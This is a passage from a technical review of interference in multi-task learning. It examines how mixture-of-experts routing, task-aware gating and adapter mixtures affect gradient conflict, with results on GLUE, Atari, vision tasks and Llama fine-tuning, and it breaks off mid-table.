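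Script matters more here than language similarity did in Shaham and colleagues' translation experiments. Chang and colleagues found that when the target language had plenty of text, adding similar languages did slightly more harm than adding dissimilar ones. It is therefore still unclear whether choosing similar languages reduces interference.

### More languages or more competing text?

Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages had a large effect on the loss, while Shaham and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed amount of competing text among more languages, whereas Longpre and colleagues gave each new language as much text as the old ones, so adding languages also added competing text. That additional text probably causes most of the harm.

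Results from larger models fit this explanation. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The added languages were rare, so they contributed little text. At a temperature of 3.3, which gives rare languages more weight, the loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that it rose because text in rare languages is often of poor quality and because English gets less help from related languages such as German and French.

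They also tested whether English harms other languages directly or only by reducing how much of their text the model trains on. In models with 1.1 billion parameters and a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the loss on 29 other languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the text. When they kept those languages at 90 billion tokens and added English to that, the loss on those languages barely changed, even with English at 60%. In these models, most of the harm came from having less text in the other languages.

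Adding languages harms smaller models more, even when each language keeps all its text. Under that condition, Dag and colleagues found that going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss of dense models with up to 590 million parameters. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. Adding languages beyond a small number lowered performance both when the total data grew and when it stayed fixed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of limited capacity from that of interference or reduced training on each language.

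### What this means for experts

If a larger dense model removes most of the interference, part of any benefit from experts may come from having more weights. Quadrupling the parameters from 44 million to 176 million was enough to protect Spanish, and expert models often add far more. The largest model that Dag and colleagues trained uses 1.15 billion parameters for each token but stores 21.23 billion, more than 18 times as many. Their scaling law, which includes the number of experts, doesn't separate the effect of this extra capacity from the effect of routing.

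We can't tell from the dense results how large that part is. Each token uses only a few experts, so a billion stored expert parameters are probably less useful than a billion dense ones. Extra capacity may also reduce interference partly by separating tasks, since a wide dense network has room to keep their features apart without a router. Experts could still be useful if they achieve the same reduction with less computation per token, especially where a larger dense model would be too slow or expensive.

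These studies also leave open how far the capacity explanation extends beyond languages. Two languages express many of the same facts and ideas, so a model can use much of what it learns for both. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* argues that weakly related tasks compete for capacity, which makes negative transfer unavoidable unless the model grows or gives them separate parts. Adding unrelated tasks may therefore require a model to grow faster than the language results suggest.

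Interference is harder to remove when two tasks require opposite answers to the same question, such as "yes" and "no". If the input doesn't identify the task, a model of any size does best on an equal mixture of the two by giving each answer a 50% chance. Experts would not help either, unless the router received the task label. Translation models avoid this problem because a tag in the input names the target language.

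With such a label, a large enough dense model could in principle learn both answers. But these studies did not train models on tasks that require opposite answers, such as following the instructions in a document and ignoring them, so they don't show how much capacity a model needs to learn such tasks without interference.

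## How does routing to experts keep tasks apart, and what stays shared?

Expert routing reduces interference only if conflicting tasks update different weights. Adding experts doesn't guarantee this, because two tasks can spread their tokens over the same experts in the same proportions. Most designs also leave much of the network shared, including the attention layers.

### What an expert layer computes

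Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer usually replaces the feed-forward network with several networks of the same shape. Gupta, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsely Activated Mixture-of-Experts are Robust Multi-Task Learners*, describe the standard calculation. For a token with representation x, it works as follows:

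1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score: s = Wx.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: p_i = exp(s_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its probability: y = Σ p_i × E_i(x).

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x), though some designs first rescale the two weights to add up to 1. The third and fourth experts are not run on this token and receive no gradient from it, which is how routing can keep a task from changing an expert.

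The router learns through the probabilities in the last step. If a larger contribution from the first expert would lower the loss, the gradient raises that expert's score. Gupta and colleagues start with router weights close to zero and identical experts, each a copy of the feed-forward network in a pre-trained model, so the experts become different only because they receive different tokens.

Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns faster, which makes the router choose it more often. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly over the experts. A common version adds this term to the loss:

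balancing loss = α × N × Σ f_i × P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant. With k = 1, the part after α equals 1 when the experts are used equally and approaches N when one expert gets everything. Its gradient lowers the probabilities of overused experts.

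The balancing term counts tokens regardless of their task. With four equally large tasks and four experts, it could be satisfied if each task used its own expert or if every task spread across all four. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), routing stayed diffuse with this kind of term, and tasks lined up with experts only after the researchers added a loss that rewards that alignment.

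Load balancing can work against keeping tasks apart. If each mini-batch contains a single task, as in MT-DNN, and the balancing term applies within each mini-batch, it pushes every task to use all the experts evenly. Unequal dataset sizes cause a similar problem. MNLI supplies about 41% of the GLUE examples, so if texts are of similar length, a perfectly even load over four experts would require MNLI to use at least two of them.

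### What the router knows about the task

The main kinds of routing differ in what the router uses to choose experts:

| Routing | What the router uses | What it needs at inference | What happens on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The token's representation | The input only | The existing router handles it, though its choices may not suit the task |
| Task-level | The task label | The task label | Someone must assign experts or train a new label |
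| Task-aware gating | The token's representation and the task's own router | The input and the task label | The task needs a new router or one borrowed from a related task |

Token-level routing can separate tasks only if the router receives different representations for their tokens. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same input goes to the same experts whatever the task. In an encoder with separate output heads, the input may not identify the task. The router could still separate film reviews from Quora questions, but not two tasks that require different predictions about the same review. In a text-to-text model, attention can carry information from the instruction to the other tokens, so routers in later layers can use it to choose experts.

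Task-level routing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the tokens. *Many Task Learning with Task Routing* (Strezoski, van Noord and Worring, 2019) describes an early, related method for image classification. It gives each task a fixed random subset of the units in each layer and switches the others off. The sharing ratio ranges from 0, which produces separate networks, to 1, which produces ordinary hard parameter sharing. On a collection of bird photographs with up to 312 tasks, a ratio of 0.4 worked best.

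Task-level routing also saves memory, because a user who needs only one task can load only its experts. Token-level routing requires all the experts to be available, since any token might need any of them. In Zhu and colleagues' Uni-Perceiver-MoE, each expert is a single matrix, and each expert's weight is the same for every token of a task. The model can therefore merge the chosen matrices into one before use, so it does no more computation than a dense model.

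Task-aware gating replaces the shared router matrix W with a separate matrix for each task. The same token can then go to different experts in different tasks, though it can also go to the same one. The routers add far fewer weights than the experts do. In Gupta and colleagues' example, which has six layers, four experts per layer and eight tasks, the routers contain 74,000 weights, while the extra experts add about 21 million.

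Other designs give the router partial information about the task. *MoEMB* (2026) tests adding a bias to each expert's score, computed from either the task label or the instruction. The bias makes the router more likely to choose certain experts for a given task, but the token can still change the choice. The version that uses the instruction needs no label and can respond to instructions for new tasks.

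Zhu and colleagues instead describe each token with eight yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the task's input includes images and whether its output includes text. A new task can reuse these attributes, so it doesn't need a new label. However, the router can't distinguish between tasks with the same attributes. All the GLUE tasks take text and could express their answers as text, so this method would not separate them.

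A router that is given a task label may rely on the label and ignore the content. *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (2025) proposes hiding the label more often as training proceeds, for example by raising the share of hidden labels from 50% to 90%, so that the router has to learn to route inputs without it.

### From MMoE to PLE

Task-specific routers first became popular in recommendation systems. *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced MMoE, in which all tasks share the same experts but each task has its own router, called a gate. The gate uses a softmax to give every expert a positive weight, and the model adds up the weighted outputs.

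MMoE therefore mixes the experts densely. A task can lower an expert's weight but cannot make it zero, so every task's gradient reaches every expert, and every expert must process every example. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping only the highest weights to save computation, but they didn't test this.

"Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts" compares MMoE, which has a separate gate for each task, with a version that has one gate for both tasks and with a hard-parameter-sharing network of about the same size. The experiments used artificial tasks whose similarity could be controlled. When the tasks became less similar, MMoE's loss changed little, while the one-gate version got clearly worse. This suggests that separate gates help when tasks differ.

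But both expert models also beat hard parameter sharing when the two tasks were identical apart from noise. The tasks' objectives did not conflict, so the experts must have helped in another way. Over 200 runs, the best results of the three designs were similar, but hard parameter sharing produced bad runs more often. Much of the experts' advantage therefore came from more reliable training.

Google also tested MMoE in its live recommendation system. Hard parameter sharing lowered engagement, such as clicks, by 0.22% compared with a model trained only to predict engagement. Replacing hard sharing with MMoE raised engagement by 0.25%, enough to recover the loss, and raised a measure of user satisfaction by 2.65%.

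Nothing in MMoE makes its experts specialize. *Heterogeneous Multi-task Learning with Expert Diversity* (2021) notes that the experts differ only because of their random starting weights. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, found that two tasks in a video recommendation system gave MMoE's experts similar weights. The tasks were to predict how much of a video a user would watch and whether viewing time would pass a threshold.

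Tang and colleagues addressed this by reserving experts for each task. In CGC, the simpler version of their design, each task's gate combines shared experts with that task's own experts. The gate isn't connected to experts reserved for other tasks, so those experts receive no gradient from that task.

PLE stacks several such levels. In the lower levels, the shared part of the network also combines outputs from every task's reserved experts, so those experts can still receive gradients from other tasks. The reserved experts are completely separated by task only at the top level.

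In a four-week test at Tencent, each design had these effects compared with single-task models:

| Model | Views per user | Watch time per user |
|---|---|---|
| Hard parameter sharing | −1.65% | −1.79% |
| MMoE | +1.94% | +1.73% |
| MMoE with several levels | +1.96% | +1.10% |
| CGC | +3.92% | +2.75% |
| PLE | +4.17% | +3.57% |

CGC did better than both versions of MMoE, so PLE's extra levels cannot explain the whole improvement. Reserving experts probably helped, but Tang and colleagues tuned the number of experts in each design instead of keeping the total number of weights equal, so differences in size may also have contributed.

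### How routing changes gradient conflict

The gradient for an expert layer consists of one block of numbers for each expert. The inner product of two tasks' gradients is therefore a sum over experts:

g_A · g_B = g_A1 · g_B1 + g_A2 · g_B2 + … + g_AN · g_BN

Here g_A1 is task A's gradient for the first expert, and so on. If task B doesn't use that expert, g_B1 and the first product are both zero. An expert that serves only one task therefore contributes nothing to gradient conflict.

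If four experts start out identical and the tokens each one receives are typical of their task, an expert that gets 30% of a task's tokens gets 0.3 times the gradient that a dense layer would get from that task. This ignores the router's weights.

If task A splits its tokens across four experts in the shares (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and task B in the shares (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0), they overlap only on the second expert. The inner product of their gradients is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times its dense value, and the squared length of each gradient is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 times its dense value. The cosine between the gradients therefore falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 16%, of its dense value.

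If both tasks instead spread their tokens evenly over the four experts, the inner product falls to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 times its dense value. But the squared lengths also fall to a quarter, so the cosine doesn't change.

The earlier gradients, (3, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, show the effect of a step for A alone with step size s:

| How the tasks use the layer | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Cosine |
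|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | −10s | +2s | −0.45 |
| Both spread evenly over four experts | −2.5s | +0.5s | −0.45 |
| Overlap on one expert, as above | −5.8s | +0.18s | −0.07 |
| One expert each, with no overlap | −10s | 0 | 0 |

Adding experts doesn't by itself separate tasks. With an even spread across experts, the harm to task B falls to a quarter, but so does task A's progress. Taking steps four times as large would restore both the harm and the progress, and Adam's rescaling of updates has much the same effect.

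When two tasks' gradients have a positive inner product, the same routing shrinks it too, so each task gains less from the other's training. This would be a poor outcome for MNLI and RTE, since RTE improves so much when the two train together. An ideal router would separate the tokens whose gradients conflict and let the others share experts, even if they belong to different tasks.

Some recent methods try to do this directly. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) adds a training objective that groups examples or tokens with similar gradients. Its premise is that experts can be used evenly without specializing. *MoEMB* tests an objective that pushes two tasks toward different experts when the tasks' router gradients oppose each other.

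### A bound on conflict, and its assumptions

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, derive a general bound on conflict in an expert layer. They measure conflict as the negative of the cosine, so that higher values mean more conflict:

conflict between A and B ≤ C × cos(u, v)

C is the worst conflict between the tasks on any single expert. The list u contains the length of task A's gradient for each expert, including the effect of the routing weights, and v contains the same for task B. In the four-expert example, u is proportional to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and v to (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0), so cos(u, v) is 0.16. If the tasks use the experts in the same proportions, cos(u, v) is 1 and the bound gives no reduction.

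Pu and colleagues conclude that the bound is strictly lower for an expert layer than for a dense layer. This requires a further assumption, because C is the worst conflict on one expert, not the conflict in a dense layer. An expert that receives only the tokens on which two tasks disagree could have a stronger conflict than a dense layer, where other tokens would offset the disagreement.

They then consider two stages of training. Early on, the router doesn't yet favor any expert, and they assume each task is routed to one expert at random. The bound on the expected conflict is then C times the probability that at least two tasks share an expert. With eight experts, this probability is 12.5% for two tasks, 59% for four and 99.8% for eight. With more tasks than experts, it is 100%, so the bound is C, which shows no reduction in conflict.

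Even these figures may be too favorable, because a router without preferences would more likely spread each task's tokens across all the experts than send them all to one. The tasks would then use the experts in the same proportions, which would leave the cosine unchanged.

Later in training, they assume that each task has settled on its own set of experts. If A uses a experts, B uses b experts and U of them are in both sets, the expected conflict is at most about:

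C × U ÷ (a × b)

The fraction is the chance that one random choice from each set gives the same expert. It is zero if the sets don't overlap, and 4 ÷ 16, or a quarter, if both tasks use the same four experts. When each task has many tokens spread evenly over those four experts, the inner product falls to a quarter, but the cosine stays the same. The formula therefore overstates the benefit for tasks with overlapping sets.

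The argument that routers will find such sets relies on an earlier proof for a single classification task. Pu and colleagues extend it to several tasks by assuming that the tasks' inputs form distinct clusters, each with a recognizable signal. This assumption is reasonable for video games that look different, but less so for language tasks with similar texts. Pu and colleagues suggest that a task label could supply the missing signal.

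### What happened in multitask game playing

Pu and colleagues also measured conflict in models that learn to play games by predicting the results of possible actions and planning ahead. They trained two four-block transformers on eight Atari games. One had dense feed-forward networks. In the other, each block had a router that chose one of eight experts, plus a ninth expert that processed every token. For each model, they recorded the conflict between the two games that conflicted most.

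Routing reduced conflict between the games' gradients in the expert layers and at their input, compared with the dense model. It made little difference to conflict at the output of the image encoder, which comes before the transformer and is shared by all the games.

Within the expert layers, most of the conflict was in the expert that processed every token, and the eight routed experts had almost none. Over training, each game's tokens also became concentrated on fewer experts, which is consistent with routing having separated the games.

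Part of the reduction may be a measurement artifact. Each routed expert receives fewer tokens than a dense layer, so its gradients are noisier, and noise pulls the cosines between task gradients toward zero. Pu and colleagues don't report correcting for this.

The researchers then built a full model, ScaleZero, and trained it on 26 Atari games. In these scores, 1 corresponds to human performance:

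| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dense models | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Joint dense model | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Joint expert model (ScaleZero) | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Joint training lowered the dense model's mean score, and ScaleZero more than recovered the loss. However, ScaleZero's median score was no better than the joint dense model's, so the improvement was not general. Pu and colleagues acknowledge some remaining interference, especially in a few games that require difficult exploration or have unusual rules.

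ScaleZero also differs from the joint dense model in its image encoder and form of normalization, not only in its routing. Its transformer stores 255 million parameters, compared with 57 million in the dense model, though both use about 56 million at a time. In separate tests on eight games, adding experts helped more than any other single change, including a new image encoder and a task label in the input. But those tests did not include a dense model with as many stored parameters as the expert model, so they can't separate the effect of routing from that of capacity.

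On 18 simulated movement tasks, ScaleZero averaged 770 and separate dense models averaged 787. Pu and colleagues don't report results for a dense model trained jointly on these tasks, so it is unclear how much interference there was to remove.

### What all the tasks still share

Most mixture-of-experts models turn only the feed-forward networks into experts. Every task still uses and updates the same attention weights, token embeddings and normalization parameters. With token-level routing, the tasks also share the router.

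The shared part can be large. The small model that Gupta and colleagues use most has six layers, representations of 384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which works out to about 11.5 million weights in the embeddings and 3.5 million in the attention layers. All tasks share these 15 million weights, about a third of the 44 million in the expert version. Each token passes through only one expert per layer, so the shared weights make up about two-thirds of the 22 million active for a token, counting the whole embedding table.

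Sharing these weights isn't always harmful. Two tasks update the same token embedding only if both contain that token, and both may use attention in similar ways. But Hao and colleagues found strong conflict between text and images in both attention and feed-forward weights. Feed-forward experts don't remove the conflict in attention weights, though they may change the gradients that reach those weights.

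A shared router can itself cause interference. If one task would do better if a token went to the first expert, and another task would do better if the same token went to the second, their gradients push the router's scores in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues introduced task-aware gating partly to avoid this conflict.

Some designs separate more of the network. Zhu and colleagues also turn the matrices in the attention layers into experts, and Pu and colleagues give each of the simulated movement tasks its own input encoder. Other designs share more by adding an expert that processes every token, as ScaleZero does. That expert can store what the tasks have in common, but it also brings back hard parameter sharing inside the expert layer.

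## Does expert routing reduce interference between different tasks?

Expert routing seems to reduce interference when tasks differ a lot, such as classifying images and predicting hidden words. The evidence is weaker for text tasks. On GLUE, joint training hurt a dense model so little that experts had almost no interference to reduce. When researchers fine-tune large language models, one large add-on module often does as well as several smaller ones with a router. Many studies can't settle the question because they show only that an expert model scores higher, not that it has less interference.

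### Four experts per layer on GLUE

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues ran the test closest to MT-DNN. They started from MiniLM, a six-layer encoder distilled from BERT-large, and replaced each feed-forward network with four copies of itself, which serve as experts. Each token goes to one expert per layer, so the expert models do about as much computation per token as the dense one. One expert model uses one router for all tasks, and the other uses task-aware gating.

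They trained each model jointly on eight GLUE tasks (all except WNLI), sampling the tasks in proportion to their size, and then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task. These are the scores on the development data:

| Task | Dense, trained alone | Dense, joint | Experts, common router | Experts, task-aware gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.7 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
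| STS-B | 88.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| CoLA | 41.8 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 41.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| QQP | 90.6 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| MNLI | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Average | 80.9 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.5 |

Task-aware gating raises the average score by just under half a point over the dense joint model, and the whole gain comes from RTE and MRPC. The other six tasks lose about 0.2 points on average, with CoLA losing 1 point.

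The two gains rest on few examples. RTE has 277 development examples, so 3.2 points is about nine answers. On MRPC, 1.7 points is seven answers out of 408. Clark and colleagues found that joint models' scores on both tasks varied between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1 point. Gupta and colleagues report the best of three runs for each score, but those runs repeat only the fine-tuning, so they don't show how much repeating the joint training would change the result.

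It is also odd that RTE gains the most, because only its own few examples train its router. Gupta and colleagues warn that the routers of the smallest tasks may get too little training.

The dense model had little interference for the experts to remove. Joint training lowered its scores on only three tasks, by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 0.1 each on QNLI and MNLI. With task-aware gating, the losses on these tasks were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the experts did not eliminate them.

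Adding the experts doubles the stored parameters from 22 million to 44 million, and the study includes no dense model of that size. But the model with a common router has the same experts and does no better on average than the dense model. So extra weights alone don't explain the gain from task-aware gating, although separate routers might use those weights better without reducing interference.

The final fine-tuning could also have hidden a larger difference between the dense and expert models, since fine-tuning recovered most of the performance lost to joint training in MT-DNN and T5.

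### Adding CoLA and SST-2

Gupta and colleagues also ran the added-task test. They trained each model on the six tasks that compare two sentences, then trained fresh copies with CoLA and SST-2 added. The table shows scores on the three small tasks common to both mixtures, before and after the addition:

| Model | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 78.6 → 77.9 | 89.7 → 89.0 | 90.5 → 90.5 | −0.47 |
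| Experts, common router | 78.9 → 78.9 | 89.5 → 90.0 | 90.4 → 90.5 | +0.20 |
| Experts, task-aware gating | 78.2 → 81.1 | 90.9 → 90.7 | 90.4 → 90.6 | +0.97 |

The model with task-aware gating led the dense model on these tasks by 0.23 points before the addition and 1.67 points afterward, so the 1.44-point increase would count as reduced interference.

However, the result again depends on RTE, where task-aware gating got eight more answers right and the dense model got two fewer. On MRPC and STS-B alone, the average changes are −0.35 for the dense model, +0.3 with a common router and zero with task-aware gating.

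Reduced interference also can't explain why the RTE score rose, because even perfect separation of the new tasks would only have kept it the same. A real gain of 2.9 points would mean that learning to judge grammar and film reviews helps a model decide whether one sentence follows from another. That is possible, but Clark and colleagues found that adding the rest of GLUE to RTE and MNLI slightly lowered the RTE score. Most of the gain is more likely due to chance.

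The test was also mild, because CoLA and SST-2 make up only 8% of the enlarged mixture and the dense model's average over the six original tasks fell by 0.13 points.

### The comparison with MT-DNN

Task-aware gating averaged 86.9 when starting from BERT-large, compared with an average of 86.0 for MT-DNN's published development scores. Gupta and colleagues did not train their own dense joint model of this size, so differences in training and output layers may explain part of the gap.

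MT-DNN's QQP score also looks wrong. The comparison lists it as 89.2, while BERT-large trained on QQP alone and the expert model both score 91.7. The 89.2 is probably an F1 score, while the other models' scores are accuracies. If MT-DNN's accuracy were also 91.7, the gap would shrink from 0.9 to 0.6 points.

The result also depends on using four experts, since the average with two or six was 85.8, below MT-DNN. Gupta and colleagues chose four because it scored best on the same development data. In their experiment with 16 tasks, task-aware gating averaged 86.5 and separate models averaged 85.0. That experiment has no dense joint model either, so ordinary joint training might have done as well as task-aware gating.

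The experts helped on new tasks with very little data. With 235 examples from SciTail, the expert model with task-aware gating reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the dense joint model and 81.9% for a model without joint training. With ten times as many examples, the dense joint model was slightly better, at 93.3% against 92.9%. The expert model reused the MNLI router for SciTail. Replacing it with the router for film reviews lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 91.8%, so the routers had learned something specific to their tasks. This is evidence of useful transfer, but it doesn't show that the original tasks interfered less.

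### Images and text in one model

Joint training hurts performance more when tasks involve different kinds of data, so expert routing has more interference to reduce. Zhu and colleagues trained a small version of Uni-Perceiver on image classification, image captioning and predicting hidden words. They compared fully shared weights, separate weights for each task, and five ways of routing to experts, all of which used two experts at a time.

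| Weights | Classification accuracy | Caption score (BLEU) | Hidden-word perplexity (lower is better) | Relative inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 68.3 | 18.2 | 5.86 | 1.0 |
| Separate for each task | 73.5 | 20.4 | 4.48 | 1.0 |
| Experts chosen by token | 72.7 | 20.9 | 4.96 | 2.2 |
| Experts chosen by context | 73.1 | 21.5 | 4.86 | 2.6 |
| Experts chosen by modality | 72.6 | 21.8 | 5.06 | 1.0 |
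| Experts chosen by task | 73.2 | 21.2 | 4.56 | 1.0 |
| Experts chosen by attributes | 73.3 | 23.0 | 4.56 | 1.0 |

Routing by context adds a summary of the whole input to the token's own representation. Routing by modality depends only on whether the token comes from an image or text. The attributes are the eight yes-or-no descriptions of the token and its task.

Compared with using separate weights, sharing all parameters lowers classification accuracy by 5.2 points, which is clear negative transfer. Every kind of routing recovers at least 80% of that loss and beats separate weights on captions.

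Hidden-word prediction improves when the router is given information about the task. Routing by task or attributes recovers 94% of the loss from sharing, while routing by token recovers 65% and by modality only 58%. Modality routing sends text tokens from captions and from the hidden-word task to the same experts, so those two tasks can still interfere. All five versions use the same kind of expert layer, so the differences between them are better evidence that separating tasks helps than their gains over the shared model are.

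The comparison with full sharing does not control for model size. The experts and the separate weights both add parameters, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a shared dense model with as many. Even without routing, a larger dense model might have recovered part of the performance lost through sharing, as larger translation models did.

The larger versions of Uni-Perceiver were not compared with models that use separate weights for each task, so their results show that routing improves the model, not that it reduces interference. Without further tuning, attribute routing raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 80.3% in the base version and from 82.7% to 83.4% in the large one. The gain on video classification was slightly bigger in the large version, at 2.6 points compared with 2.3 in the base version.

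### Classification, detection and segmentation

*AdaMV-MoE* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained one vision model to classify images, locate objects and outline their shapes. Alternate layers contain eight experts, and one router handles classification while another handles the other two tasks. Each router starts by sending each token to one expert, and adds another expert per token when the loss on held-out data stops falling.

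Their smallest model comes with both single-task baselines and a larger dense joint model:

| Model | Classification accuracy | Detection precision | Segmentation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dense models | 73.0 | 39.8 | 36.1 |
| Joint dense model | 68.3 | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Larger joint dense model | 70.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Joint experts, common router | 72.6 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Joint experts, separate routers | 73.0 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

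(Detection and segmentation were trained together in one of the two separate models.)

Enlarging the dense model recovers a little over 40% of the loss from joint training. The expert model with separate routers recovers nearly all of it on classification and about 80% on the other two tasks. It uses fewer parameters per image than the larger dense model, at most 19.0 million compared with 20.4 million. But judging by its layer sizes, it stores about 38 million parameters in total, so the larger dense model does not control for its full capacity.

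Training time is a more serious problem, because the expert model trained on classification alone for 300,000 steps before 200,000 steps of joint training, while the dense joint models had only the joint steps. Chen and colleagues also gave the same extra training to TAPS, a dense method that keeps some weights specific to each task. In the small model, TAPS reached only 69.3% on classification, so longer training doesn't fully explain the expert model's advantage there.

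Expert routing might reduce interference in a larger model. With ViT-Base, classification accuracy was 74.2% for the dense joint model, 78.5% for TAPS and 78.6% for the experts, while all three detection scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The experts therefore had an advantage over the dense model only on classification, the task with extra training, and TAPS had nearly the same advantage without experts.

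The benefit also depended on the design. With 32 experts instead of eight, the small model's detection precision fell to 36.3, slightly below that of the dense joint model. Classification accuracy was 69.4% with expert layers only in the first half of the network, compared with 73.2% with them only in the second half. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that their tasks conflicted more in a later block than in an earlier one.

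Tasks can be separated without a learned router. In *Mitigating Task Interference in Multi-Task Learning via Explicit Task Routing*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2023) give each layer one branch shared by all tasks and a private branch for each task. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the layer the tasks share. They report that private branches reduce interference but don't eliminate it, as one would expect when the tasks still share a branch.

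### Task-level experts for 120 text tasks

GLUE contains only a few tasks, and several of them are closely related. In *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts*, Ye, Zha and Ren (2022) used 120 text tasks, each with very few training examples. They made three copies of every layer in BART-Base, a 12-layer text-to-text model. Each copy, including its attention weights, serves as an expert, and the task label alone determines which copies a task uses.

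| Model | Relative computation | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART-Base | 1 | 48.9 |
| One random copy per layer for each task | 1 | 47.3 |
| Two random copies per layer for each task | 2 | 50.4 |
| All three copies for every task | 3 | 50.0 |
| One learned copy per layer for each task | 1 | 50.5 |

The best learned routing beats ordinary BART-Base by 1.6 points with the same amount of computation. Averaging the outputs of all three copies, which doesn't separate tasks, gains 1.1 points. That leaves about 0.5 points that separating tasks could explain, only slightly more than the variation between three runs. But averaging is an imperfect control for size, because the copies start out almost identical and receive similar gradients, so they may never learn to do different things.

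Ye and colleagues did not train each task alone, so their scores don't show how much the tasks interfered. The larger BART-Large, without experts, scored 54.1, so anyone able to run it would gain more from using it than from adding experts to the smaller model.

Training the router was difficult. The successful method first learns the routes. In a second stage, it resets the experts to BART's original weights and gradually moves from averaging all three to using the learned choice. Without that stage, two versions scored 48.2 and 47.6, below ordinary BART-Base. Choosing a random expert for each example lowered the score to 41.9.

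The learned experts became important to particular kinds of task. Disabling the three experts most associated with classification reduced the score on an emotion-recognition task from 82.1 to 16.2, while disabling the three most associated with answering questions from memory left that score unchanged.

The experts also gave a better starting point for 18 new tasks. Compared with fine-tuning the original BART-Base on each new task, joint training beforehand improved scores by an average of 9.7% with the dense model, 12.3% with learned routing, and 8.1% with all three copies averaged. Here learned routing clearly outperformed the extra copies alone, but this measures transfer to new tasks, not interference among the original 120.

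### Adapters as experts in large language models

Most recent work applies experts to fine-tuning, where training a complete copy of a large model for each expert would be expensive. It uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition called an adapter:

output = Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands them to full size. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 contains about 66,000.

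A mixture of adapters trains several additions and lets a router set a weight ω for each:

output = Wx + Σ ω_i(x) × B_i A_i x

*CD-LoRA* (2026) distinguishes designs that give each adapter its own A and B from designs that share one A across several versions of B, called heads. Some designs add a router to these heads.

*Each Rank Could be an Expert* (2025) points out that a mixture of adapters is equivalent to one larger adapter with its rank divided into blocks. For example, four adapters of rank 2 form one adapter of rank 8, with four blocks that the router can turn on and off independently. The natural control is therefore a single adapter with no router and about as many weights as the whole mixture.

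Liu, Chang and Wu (2025) made this comparison in *From Isolation to Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on ten categories of task and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks they had not used in training.

| Design | Trainable share of weights | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, rank 8 | 0.06% | 37.1 | 40.7 |
| One adapter, rank 30 | 0.34% | 42.2 | 45.0 |
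| HydraLoRA, several heads with a router | 0.34% | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| R-LoRA, several heads with a router | 0.34% | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| M-LoRA, several heads without a router | 0.32% | 42.8 | 46.2 |

R-LoRA scores 5.2 points higher than the rank-8 adapter in the smaller model, but no higher than an adapter of equal size. Without the equal-size comparison, the gain from R-LoRA's larger size would have looked like a benefit of routing.

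Routing looks better on tasks the models did train on, but the improvement over a single adapter did not come from sending tasks to specialized heads. Over eight such tasks in Qwen2.5-3B, R-LoRA averaged 78.0 and a single adapter of equal size averaged 76.5. M-LoRA, which removes R-LoRA's router and adds up the outputs of all the heads, scored 78.5, and its heads were very similar to one another.

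Another experiment points to dropout, which hides random parts of each head's input during training. On five tasks, the average scores were:

| | With a router | Without a router |
|---|---|---|
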